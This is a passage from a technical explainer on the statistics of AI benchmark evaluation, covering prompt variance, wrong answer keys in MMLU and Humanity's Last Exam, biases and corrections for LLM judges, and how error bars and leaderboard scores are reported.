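Suppose a model scores 80% on 198 items, so the ordinary standard error is 2.8 points, and *s* is 3 points. With one prompt, the total standard error is 4.1 points, and the 95% interval should extend 8 points each way instead of 5.6. With ten prompts, the total standard error falls to 3.0 points. The tester can assign one of the ten prompts to each item at random, which takes no more answers than an ordinary run. Estimating *s* takes more answers, because the tester has to run many items with several prompts each. When comparing two models, the tester should give both the same prompt on each item.

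The same approach works for variants of the questions. Humanity's First Exam computes its intervals by resampling whole families (clusters) of items. With 136 families, Astra's score of 92.4% has a standard error of up to 2.3 points.

*Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) recommends reporting the average over paraphrases along with other measures, such as how often a model answers at least one paraphrase of a question correctly and how often it answers all of them correctly.

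These wider intervals still depend on which prompts and variants the tester considers reasonable, since nobody has a complete list to draw from. They also don't correct for contamination, because a model that has memorized an answer will usually still give it when the prompt changes. Estimating the error from contamination requires new questions, such as a set written to match the original benchmark.

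## Checks by people: answer keys and automatic graders

To find wrong answer keys, someone has to work out the answers independently and compare them with the keys. The programs and LLM judges that grade models' answers need checking too.

### Errors in MMLU

In *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema, Leang and colleagues, 2024), 14 experts rechecked 100 randomly chosen questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects. For each question, a reviewer decided whether the wording and options were clear, then whether exactly one option was correct, then whether the answer key gave that option. The reviewers also looked up the original source where they could find it. The 5,700 rechecked questions are known as MMLU-Redux.

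More than 9% of these questions had an error. After adjusting for the different number of questions in each subject, Gema and colleagues estimate that 6.49% of all MMLU questions have one. Virology had by far the highest error rate, at 57%. A third of the virology questions had a wrong key and another 14% were unclear. Many errors seem to come from copying the questions from their source. In some chemistry items, for example, part of the question had become option A and the real option D was missing. One econometrics item refers to an "equation 16" that it doesn't include.

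For five subjects, the team measured how well three reviewers agreed on which questions had errors. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from 0.64 in human sexuality to 1.0 in formal logic. The error rate is therefore fairly reliable, but it depends partly on the reviewers' judgement.

The paper's claim that these errors change the ranking of models is weaker. Llama 3.1 405B rose from 16th to first in virology when faulty questions were excluded, but only 43 questions remained, and the scores imply that first and tenth place were three questions apart. The original scores also came from a public leaderboard rather than from the run that produced the new scores. GPT-4's score in human sexuality fell from 91% to 43%, and a problem with the evaluation harness is a much more likely cause than the removal of faulty questions. Removal alone could cause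 that drop only if about 84 of every 100 questions were faulty and GPT-4 had answered all of those correctly.

In a newer study, Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder ran 12 models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on 5,406 MMLU questions to find ones worth checking, according to EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026). Of the 69 disputed questions, 63 had a wrong key, and the models' shared answer was right in 61 cases. The 63 wrong keys are 1.2% of the questions tested. This is compatible with the estimate of 6.49%, because that estimate also counts unclear questions and a search based on disputes misses any wrong key that the models match.

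### Errors in Humanity's Last Exam

In July 2025 the research organization FutureHouse published a check of the 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam, using independent specialists and an AI agent that searches scientific papers. Ríos (2025) reports in *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* that published research contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%, while the other 20% depended on interpretation. FutureHouse then released a smaller, vetted set of questions (The Decoder, *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*).

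The exam's organizers, Phan and colleagues, found a lower rate. They estimate that experts disagree with about 18% of the answers in biology, chemistry and health, compared with 15.4% for the whole exam. The 18% rises to 25% if one dissenting reviewer is enough to count against an answer, so much of the dispute is about how to combine reviewers' opinions. With 321 questions, FutureHouse's 30% has a standard error of 2.6 points, so chance could account for most of the remaining gap.

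The organizers responded with HLE-Rolling, a version they update as people report problems, and, in September 2026, with HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions. Artificial Analysis now uses HLE-Diamond in its main index and lists the original exam as a legacy test.

The most thorough recheck, *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), covers all 2,500 questions. Outside specialists first judged each question, its answer and its explanation, and several models tried each question eight times. In-house experts then decided whether the question could stay unchanged. If it had a fixable fault, two separate teams proposed corrections, and the in-house experts chose or combined them. Of the 2,500 questions, 668 passed unchanged, 1,143 passed after revision and 689 remained uncertain.

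Many revisions changed only the explanation, which isn't scored, and the uncertain questions may be fine, so these numbers don't mean that three-quarters of the answers were wrong. The table gives scores on the text-only questions before and after revision. "Changed questions" are those with new wording or a new answer.

| Model | All, original | All, revised | Changed questions, original | Changed questions, revised |
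|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |

For most models, the overall gain is about 26% of the gain on the changed questions, which implies that the revision changed the wording or answer of roughly a quarter of the text-only questions. That share is higher than the organizers' 15.4%, but it includes formatting repairs. The revision broke one tie but otherwise left the order of the models the same.

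The revised scores may be somewhat too high. The experts could re-examine questions that strong models repeatedly failed, and models suggested some of the repairs. Both steps could bring the answer key closer to the models' answers, although the experts made the final decisions. Zhai and colleagues work at Alibaba, whose Qwen models were among those tested.

Some corrections are also debatable. One question was about speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts tokens and a larger one accepts or rejects them. The task was to say how often drafts are accepted if both models are the same. The original answer was slightly less than always, because the chip may round the two calculations differently. The correction changed this to always, which is right in theory, but the original answer describes what can happen on real hardware.

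### How wrong keys change scores

If 5% of the keys are wrong, even a perfect model scores only 95%, as in the earlier example. More generally, let *w* be the share of items with wrong keys, *a* the model's accuracy on the other items, and *m* the share of wrong keys that its answers match. Then

score = (1 − w)a + wm

A model can match a wrong key by making the same mistake as the person who wrote it, by guessing, or by having memorized the benchmark. Suppose 5% of the keys are wrong, and a model has memorized all the wrong keys and gets 96% of the other items right. It scores 0.95 × 0.96 + 0.05, or 96.2%, which is higher than the 95% a perfect model would score.

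Gema and colleagues found that in professional law and formal logic, some models did at least as well on the faulty questions as on the sound ones, which may mean that the questions were in their training data. But a badly worded question can still lead to the intended answer, so the result is only weak evidence of memorization.

Wrong keys matter more as models improve, because they account for a larger share of the points a model loses. The next table assumes that 5% of the keys are wrong and that the model never matches them.

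| Accuracy on sound items | Score | Share of lost points due to wrong keys |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 57.0% | 12% |
| 90% | 85.5% | 34% |
| 98% | 93.1% | 72% |

Wrong keys can also reverse the ranking of two models whose accuracy is near 100%. A model with 96% accuracy on the items with correct keys scores 93.7% if it matches half of the wrong keys, which puts it above the 98% model in the table. Wrong keys could not reverse the order of two models with 60% and 80% accuracy, because matching every wrong key adds only 5 points.

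### Finding the wrong keys

Checking every answer takes a lot of work, so reviewers often start with items where strong models' answers differ from the key. This finds many errors quickly, but the items are not a random sample, so their error rate is a poor estimate of the error rate in the rest of the benchmark.

In *From Small to Large* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 checked 612 questions from a medical test without knowing how any of the 12 tested models had answered. A second reviewer, instructed to defend the published answer key, then re-examined each question that Claude had flagged.

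| Group of questions | Number checked | Flags that the second reviewer upheld |
|---|---|---|
| All 12 models wrong | 107 | 65 (61%) |
| Four leading models disagreed | 445 | 60 (13%) |
| Random sample of those all 12 got right | 60 | 0 |

Flags were upheld on 20% of the 612 questions, but the share of faulty questions in the whole benchmark may differ. No flags were upheld on the questions that every model solved (last row), though by Wilson's method up to 6% of them could still be faulty. Only 22 of the 125 upheld flags were for a plainly wrong key. Most of the others were for ambiguous questions or for a second answer that was just as good.

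Removing all 125 questions raised every model's score by 2 to 3 points and hardly changed their ranking. Part of this rise was automatic, since every model had failed 65 of the removed questions. In general, correcting only the answer keys that differ from the models' answers inflates scores, because wrong answers that match a wrong key are still marked correct.

Checking a random sample of the unflagged items helps to fix this. Suppose models flag 100 of 1,000 keys, and reviewers find that 60 of these are wrong. The reviewers also check 100 random items from the other 900 and find 2 wrong keys, which suggests about 18 wrong keys in that group. The estimated total is then 60 + 18 = 78 wrong keys in 1,000, or 7.8%.

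Agreement between models can't replace a check by people. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) ran three models on 1,500 questions about images. For 8.9% of the questions, all the readable answers agreed on an option other than the key. But when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 64% to 74% of the time, compared with about 26% if their mistakes had been unrelated. Yue and Vance's models were right far more often when they agreed against the key, perhaps because there were 12 of them and MMLU is easy for current models.

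Simple automatic checks can raise false alarms too. *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)* (2026) used a program to find exam questions whose official answer had changed between years. The program flagged 27, but people who read them found only two real conflicts. Fourteen of the others depended on a picture, such as a heart trace, that had changed while the text stayed the same.

### Errors by automatic graders

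Even with a perfect answer key, the grader can misjudge an answer. How many grading errors a recheck finds depends on which answers it accepts as equivalent to the key. In Cacioli's free-text test, a stricter recheck lowered the count of wrongly rejected answers from 83 to 73.

LLM judges score some answers too high and others too low. *Reliability, validity, and diagnostic evidence for multi-model LLM short-answer scoring* (2026) compared three LLM judges on about 1,000 short answers, with a pass mark of 3.

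| Judge | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 77 | 77 | 154 |
| DeepSeek | 86 | 73 | 159 |
| Qianwen | 44 | 125 | 169 |
| All three combined | 53 | 103 | 156 |

GPT and Qianwen made similar numbers of errors, but Qianwen was much stricter, so it would give the same model a lower score. Combining the judges barely helped because they tended to make the same mistakes. All three were wrong on 89 answers. If their errors had been independent, they would all have been wrong on only about four.

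Judges also have preferences unrelated to correctness. Arawjo cites research showing that they favour longer or more confident answers, answers in a certain position, and their own answers. When a judge compares two answers, a tester can control for position by asking again with the order reversed and counting a win only if the same answer wins both times. This does not correct for preferences about length or style.

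Arawjo simulated how a judge's preference for length could hide a real improvement. In the simulation, a student shortens an AI tool's feedback and has a judge score, out of 25, 60 examples of the old and new versions. The new version is actually 1.5 points better, but the judge gives longer feedback higher scores and rates the new version 0.08 points worse. The judge's scores still agree closely with human scores (0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement). After a correction based on 15 human scores for each version, the estimated improvement is 1.43 points, with an interval from 0.53 to 2.32.

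### Why high agreement isn't enough

Researchers often check a judge against some human scores, report high agreement, and then run significance tests on the judge's scores as if people had given them. These tests account for chance but not bias. As the number of answers grows, the standard error shrinks but a small bias in favour of one model does not, so the bias eventually looks like a significant difference between models.

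Suppose two models each get 70% of questions right. The judge accepts every right answer and none of model B's wrong answers, but it accepts 20% of model A's wrong answers because they sound confident. A therefore scores 76% and B scores 70%. The judge agrees with people on 97% of all answers. Chance alone would give 59% agreement, so kappa is (0.97 − 0.59) / (1 − 0.59), or about 0.93. Yet with 1,000 answers from each model, the unpaired standard error of the difference is 2.0 points, so A's false lead of 6 points is highly significant.

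In Arawjo's simulations, the rate of false positives could rise with agreement. For ratings from 1 to 5, it was highest when agreement was around 0.80 to 0.90, and it returned to the intended 5% only above 0.99, probably because a judge with little random error has less noise masking its bias. For right-or-wrong scores, higher kappa reduced the rate, but it was still about 37% at a kappa of 0.81. These rates depend on how much bias the simulation included, so a real judge could do better or worse.

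Arawjo also found the problem in real data. Six language models graded 860 student essays on four topics, and their average scores differed significantly between topics (p = 0.0002). Trained human raters' scores for the same essays showed no significant difference (p = 0.47). The models' agreement with people was 0.66 on a version of kappa, a level researchers usually call "substantial". Arawjo chose the topics because the human scores were nearly equal, so the example shows that a judge with substantial agreement can produce a false finding, but not how often this happens.

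### Correcting with known error rates

If a tester knows how often a judge makes each kind of mistake, simple algebra can correct the score. Let *t* be the share of right answers that the judge accepts, *f* the share of wrong answers that it accepts, and *p* the model's true accuracy. The observed score is tp + f(1 − p), which gives

p = (observed score − f) / (t − f)

If a judge accepts 95% of right answers and 15% of wrong ones, an observed score of 55% means a true accuracy of (0.55 − 0.15) / (0.95 − 0.15), or 50%.

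The correction makes the result less certain. Dividing by 0.80 raises the standard error by a quarter, and the error rates are themselves estimates. If people measured them separately from the main test, the standard error is approximately

SE = √( SE(observed)² + p² × SE(t)² + (1 − p)² × SE(f)² ) / (t − f)

With 1,000 judged answers, the observed score has a standard error of 1.6 points. If the error rates come from 100 right and 100 wrong answers that people labelled, the corrected score has a standard error of 3.3 points.

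This method assumes that the judge makes mistakes at the same rates for every model. If the judge accepts 25% of the wrong answers from a more persuasive model whose true accuracy is 50%, the observed score is 60% and the corrected score is 56%. Testers comparing models should therefore measure the judge's error rates separately for each model.

### Correcting with a human-labelled sample

Prediction-powered inference corrects the average directly. The judge grades every answer, people grade a random sample, and the difference between the two on that sample is an estimate of the judge's bias. Suppose the judge's average is 0.80 on all the answers. On the labelled ones, it is 0.82 and the human average is 0.74, so the judge is 0.08 too generous. The corrected score is

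0.80 + (0.74 − 0.82) = 0.72

If N is the number of answers the judge graded and n the much smaller number that people labelled, the standard error is approximately

SE = √( Var(judge) / N + Var(human − judge) / n )

Suppose N is 2,000 and n is 100, and that among the labelled answers, the judge gave credit to 10 that people marked wrong, and people gave credit to two that the judge marked wrong. The variance of the judge's scores is 0.16, and the variance of the differences is 0.12 − 0.08², or about 0.114. The standard error is then 3.5 points, and the 95% interval runs from about 65% to 79%. Using only the 100 human labels would give a standard error of 4.4 points. Using only the raw judge scores would give 0.9 points, but the narrow interval around 80% would exclude the corrected estimate.

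A newer form of the method, which Arawjo uses, gives less weight to a judge that predicts human scores poorly. With a weight of λ, the estimate becomes

human average + λ × (judge's average on all answers − judge's average on labelled answers)

A weight of 1 gives 0.72 again, and a weight of 0 ignores the judge and gives 0.74.

How much the judge helps depends on ρ, the correlation between its scores and people's. The labelled sample is worth approximately

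effective labels = n / ( 1 − ρ²(1 − n/N) )

With 30 human labels among 300 answers and a ρ² of 0.4, adding the judge's grades makes the estimate about as precise as 47 human labels would. Arawjo suggests aiming for a ρ² of at least 0.4, which corresponds to a kappa of about 0.6. Below 0.2, the judge adds so little that a tester may as well use only the human labels. These thresholds are for deciding whether a judge saves work, and the grades of a judge that meets them still need the correction.

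Arawjo's program, evalstats, requires at least 15 human labels for each model or condition and recommends 30. The tester has to choose the answers at random, because labelling only those that look suspicious would distort the estimate of the judge's bias, as with disputed answer keys. When two models answer the same items, people should label both models' answers to the same random selection of items. The tester must use other answers to improve the judge's prompt, because otherwise the judge will perform better on the labelled sample than on the remaining answers.

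If a judge and a person agree on all 30 answers in a small sample, the judge's error is zero in the formula, even though the lower limit of Wilson's interval for the true rate of agreement is 88.6%. Arawjo suggests adding two imaginary answers for each condition, one that the judge scores slightly too generously and one that it scores slightly too strictly.

### The cost and limits of human labels

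Human labels are expensive, and grading more answers with the judge can't make up for having few of them. In the example with 100 labels, grading an unlimited number of answers with the judge would lower the standard error only from 3.5 to 3.4 points. Lowering it to 2 points would take about 355 human labels. For hard science questions, each label may require a specialist to solve the problem.

Specialists also disagree. In *Assessing multiple-choice question quality in internal medicine*, three experts rated 85 exam questions. They agreed fairly well on whether a question used negative wording (kappa 0.75). But when they rated how well each question matched what students were meant to learn, all three gave the same rating to only one question. Experts should agree more often on answer keys, because whether an answer is correct is usually more definite. Still, the disputes over Humanity's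 Last Exam suggest that they disagree on many hard questions.

Several people can grade each answer and average their scores, which reduces the effect of random mistakes but costs more. Averaging doesn't remove a misconception that all the graders share. If people grade the labelled sample with the benchmark's own key, they repeat the key's errors, as the judge does, and prediction-powered inference leaves those errors in the score.

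## How scores are reported: surveys, official guidance and leaderboards

Readers can judge whether a gap between two scores is real only if the tester publishes enough detail, including the number of items, the number of runs and the settings. Surveys of papers and published results show that most testers leave some of this out.

### A review of 445 benchmark papers

Bean and colleagues reviewed papers that introduced benchmarks or substantially changed existing ones. They began with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189. They then used GPT-4o mini to remove off-topic papers, such as ones about computing speed, which left 522. A team of 29 experts kept 445 of those and answered the same questions about each one.

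| Practice | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Defined the ability they wanted to measure | 78.2% |
| Scored answers at least partly by exact match | 81.3% |
| Used an LLM judge for at least some scores | 17.1% |
| Chose at least some items at random | 17.1% |
| Compared models with a human baseline | 32.4% |
| Gave evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results | 16.0% |

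These percentages are fairly rough. Two experts separately reviewed 46 of the papers, and their agreement averaged 0.524 on a version of kappa, which for a yes-or-no question corresponds to giving the same answer 76% of the time. Even if the reviewers had missed half of the papers that used statistics, about two-thirds of all the papers would have used none. The 16.0% also includes papers that may have used an unsuitable method.

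The 27.0% figure for convenience sampling quoted earlier is probably too low. It appears in the paper's recommendations, but the results section reports that 12.3% of the papers used only convenience samples and "another 27.0%" used them in part, for a total of about 39%.

The review can't show whether practice has improved since 2024. Miller's paper on error bars came out in November of that year, too late for nearly all of these papers to use it. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies published without peer review. It covers how a benchmark's creators report results, and model developers may later report scores on it differently. OpenAI's paper on GSM8K, for example, gave standard deviations over several runs, but later announcements of GSM8K scores often gave a single percentage.

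### Published results in 2026

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) examined about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks, checking whether each result came with the basic settings needed to repeat the test, such as the temperature and the prompt. At least one setting was missing for 96.5% of the results. When a developer and an outside tester had both reported a result, the outside testers' records contained 16.6% of these settings and the developers' contained none.

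The figure for developers may understate how much they disclose, because the study drew on a shared database that may have missed settings given only in the appendix of a long PDF. But outside testers do tend to publish more than developers. Artificial Analysis gives its prompts, token limits and number of repeats, and ARC Prize now publishes scores from both of its harnesses.

For 98.2% of the combinations of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a score, so there was no other score to check it against. Where several organizations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. Different settings probably explain many of these gaps, but chance could explain some, since one model's score on AIME often changes by that much between runs.

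Even the benchmark's name can be ambiguous. Reuel and colleagues cite a report that GPT-5 scored 99.4% on MATH, when the score was for a subset of 500 problems and the full test has 5,000. At the same accuracy, a score on the subset has a standard error about three times as large as that of a score on the full test. To prevent such mix-ups, for every result their system records the group of benchmarks, the organization's collection, the benchmark, the part of it and the scoring rule.

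Developers who retrain existing models also rarely report how much their results vary between training runs. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) examined 198 randomly chosen model cards, the short documents that developers publish with their models. Of these, 73% included test scores, but only three (1.5%) included results for more than one training run.

Training again with another seed produces a different model, which may be better or worse. A developer who claims that a training method raises scores therefore needs several training runs to support the claim. Testing one finished model many times shows only how that model's scores vary, which is enough for people who just want to use it. More than half of the cards gave a fixed training seed, and in 84% of those cases it was 42, a popular joke number among programmers. Giving the seed may help someone reproduce the model, but it doesn't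 show how the model's score compares with the scores other seeds would give.

### Unlabelled error bars

Some developers now put error bars on their charts, but it is often unclear what the bars represent. Arawjo collected several examples in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, a post written when GPT-5.5 was current.

| Publisher | What the bars show | How the publisher labels them |
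|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Unclear | "Error bars computed by bootstrap sampling within problems" |
| Google DeepMind | One standard error | Accuracy ± standard error |
| Scale AI | Unclear | "Range" |
| Epoch AI | One standard error | Labelled in only two views of the chart |
| METR, an independent testing organization | 95% confidence interval | Labelled when the user points at a result |

Arawjo chose these examples informally, so they don't show how common each practice is, and the publishers may have changed their charts since.

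Anthropic's label doesn't give the confidence level or make the target clear. Taken literally, "within problems" means resampling the answers to each problem while keeping the set of problems fixed. The error bars would then apply to benchmark accuracy and exclude the variation that comes from the choice of problems. On a small test, such bars can be far too short for accuracy on new problems, as in the earlier example of ten runs on AIME 2024.

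### Standard errors or 95% intervals

Arawjo argues that charts should show 95% intervals because people tend to read any error bar as a range that almost certainly contains the true value. A bar of one standard error on each side contains the true value only about two-thirds of the time.

The best reason to publish standard errors is that other people can use them in calculations, such as estimating the uncertainty of the difference between two scores. A developer can put standard errors in a table and still draw 95% intervals on the chart, and Arawjo recommends reporting both.

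A standard error is also a poor basis for an error bar when a score on a small test is close to 100%. If a model gets 29 of 30 items right, the normal 95% interval runs from 90% to an impossible 103%. Wilson's interval runs from 83% to 99%, and a reader could not work out its asymmetry from the standard error alone. The conference's author checklist, which Zhu and colleagues include in their paper, warns against symmetric bars that extend beyond the possible range. Under the checklist, authors may use bars of one standard error if they label them. If they haven't verified that the errors are normally distributed, they should preferably describe a wider bar as two standard errors, not as a 96% confidence interval.

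Neither kind of bar is reliable for comparing two models by eye. The table gives the p-value when two models' bars just touch, assuming both scores have the same standard error.

| Bars that just touch | Models tested on different items | Same items, correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| One standard error each way | 0.16 | 0.046 |
| 95% interval | 0.006 | Below 0.001 |

When scores come from different items, bars of one standard error can be well apart even though the difference is not significant. The 95% intervals can overlap even though the difference is significant, as explained earlier. When scores come from the same items, checking whether bars of one standard error overlap is quite a good test of significance at this correlation, but a reader can't see the correlation on the chart.

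In Arawjo's opening example, GPT-5.5 looks like the clear winner on a chart with bars of one standard error. Arawjo doubles the bars to make roughly 95% intervals, finds that they overlap, and treats this as a reason to doubt the win. The doubt may be justified, but the overlap can't establish that, as Arawjo partly acknowledges in a footnote. A chart meant to compare two models should show the paired difference with its own interval.

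Arawjo also suggests replacing the hard ends of error bars with a gradual fade, which is a sensible improvement but less important than labelling the bars. In experiments by Correll and Gleicher in 2014, people judged uncertainty more accurately from charts with faded ends than from ordinary bar charts, where they tended to treat values just inside the end of an error bar as plausible and values just outside it as impossible. Arawjo's version is solid across the 95% interval and fades out towards the 99.9% interval.

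### Publishing only the best result

Even a well-labelled interval is misleading if the developer tested many versions and published only the highest score. The best-known example comes from Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard where people vote for the better of two answers from anonymous models. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) reported that Meta privately tested 27 variants there before releasing Llama 4. Meta announced a score for only one, an experimental version that differed from the model it released.

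The leaderboard's operators disputed the study. They said that any developer could submit more models for testing, that they had described private testing publicly since March 2024, and that it made no sense to publish scores for models that nobody else could try. Several of the study's researchers worked at Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard.

The best of many scores tends to be too high even when all developers have equal access, so the operators' first point, about fairness between developers, doesn't resolve the problem. As calculated earlier, the best of ten equally good variants scores about 1.5 standard errors above its true level on average. Collecting new votes after release would remove this excess. Developers would still benefit from choosing the variant that voters liked best, but that advantage reflects a real difference between the models. Publishing the number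 of private variants would let readers allow for the inflated scores without revealing anything about unreleased models.

A fixed benchmark has no new votes to correct the score, so the developer needs separate items for the final score. The same applies when choosing prompts and settings, since trying twenty prompts and keeping the best also tends to inflate the score.

Reporting only the best run is a simpler form of the same problem. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risk, includes a sample report in which a model averages 47.3% but scores 68.8% in its best run. The best run is worth reporting in a risk assessment because someone trying to misuse a model can try many times, but it would overstate the model's typical accuracy by 21.5 points.

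### Official guidance

NIST released a draft guide, NIST AI 800-2, on January 30, 2026. NIST's announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, describes the advice as voluntary and intended mainly for technical staff who test AI systems. The comment period ended on March 31, but NIST doesn't appear to have published a final version. The guide that NAAIMES released in July still links to the draft, and a list of updates from NIST through November, which may be incomplete, doesn't include a final version.

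According to the trade publication Executive Gov, the draft recommends reporting confidence intervals or standard errors. Princeton University researchers' comment to NIST says the draft also separates variation in a model's answers from variation due to the choice of items. The draft warns that a statistical analysis may leave out the effects of the prompt and the test environment. It advises testers to consider publishing results for individual items, which others would need for a paired comparison.

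NAAIMES gives similar but briefer advice on uncertainty. It recommends standard errors, confidence intervals or credible intervals in a single sentence, in a chapter on finding faults in a test. The guide does not cover how to interpret results, so it offers no method for deciding whether two models differ. It covers running the test in more detail, advising testers to ask each item several times, work out in advance how many items they need, and keep full records of the model's inputs and outputs.

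The agreement between the two guides is weak evidence that their advice is right, because the guides are not independent. The NAAIMES guide builds on the NIST draft, and NIST (2026) reports that its staff hosted a December 2025 meeting where members of the network discussed best practices.

| Guidance | Uncertainty | Repeated answers or runs |
|---|---|---|
| NIST AI 800-2 draft | Standard errors or confidence intervals | A setting to balance against cost |
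| NAAIMES | Standard errors, confidence intervals or credible intervals | Several answers per item |
| *STREAM (ChemBio)* | A measure of uncertainty, with the confidence level for any interval | State the number of runs, for full credit |
| Conference checklist | Error bars, confidence intervals or significance tests for the main claims | State which sources of variation the bars cover |

All four let the tester choose between standard errors and intervals. The conference checklist also requires testers to make clear whether an error bar shows a standard deviation or a standard error.

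The Princeton researchers want NIST to require repeated runs because two models with the same accuracy can fail in different ways. One may always fail the same tasks, so a company can give those tasks to a person, while the other fails unpredictably. This is a good argument for repeating tests of AI agents that will work unsupervised, but it is weaker for a test with thousands of items meant only to estimate average accuracy on new questions, because repeats would add little precision.

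NAAIMES also recommends a way to keep a lucky choice of prompt from inflating the score. Testers should try out prompts and settings on 70% to 80% of the items and use the remaining 20% to 30% only for the final score. This removes the bias but makes the score much less precise. On GPQA Diamond, only 40 to 59 of the 198 questions would remain, and the standard error for a model that scores 80% would rise from 2.8 points to between 5 and 6. NAAIMES acknowledges that the percentages are a rule of thumb and that the number of items matters more. For a small benchmark, it would usually be better to tune the prompt on similar questions from elsewhere and keep the whole benchmark for the final test.

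### Software and a sample results table

Free software can do most of the calculations. The evalci program by Chandrahas reads a table in which each row lists the item, model and score for one answer. It can load these results from EleutherAI's harness and Stanford's HELM. For two models, it reports the difference in their scores, a 95% interval, a p-value and the number of items.

By default, the program calculates the p-value with a permutation test. If two models are equally good, the difference between their scores on any item could just as easily have favoured the other model. The program therefore reverses the sign of each item's difference at random, calculates the new average, and repeats this many times. The p-value is the share of these averages that are at least as far from zero as the real one. Suppose model A beats model B on five items and they tie on the rest. There are 32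 ways to assign the five signs, and only two are as one-sided as the real result (all five favour A or all five favour B), so the p-value is 2/32, or about 0.06.

The software can't check whether the scores are comparable. Chandrahas notes that Meta's table of Llama 3 results doesn't show whether Meta tested the competing models itself or copied some scores from other companies. If the harnesses differed, a very small p-value might reflect that difference rather than one between the models. A results table should therefore include the test setup as well as the statistics.

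The table below uses invented figures for a reading test in which each passage has four questions. The intervals treat each passage as a cluster. The two models' intervals overlap between 81.5% and 84.1%, but the interval for the paired difference excludes zero, so the data favour model A.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Generalized accuracy: new passages and questions of the same kind | Same |
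| Items | 1,000 questions | Same |
| Clusters | 250 passages | Same |
| Answers per item | 4, averaged | Same |
| Setup | No worked examples, no tools, temperature 1, limit of 32,000 tokens, same harness version | Same |
| Versions tried on these items | 1 | 1 |
| Unusable replies, counted as wrong | 12 of 4,000 | 31 of 4,000 |
| Score | 84.0% | 81.5% |
| Standard error | 1.3 points | 1.3 points |
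| 95% confidence interval | 81.5% to 86.5% | 78.9% to 84.1% |
| Paired difference, A minus B | +2.5 points (95% interval: +0.5 to +4.5) | – |
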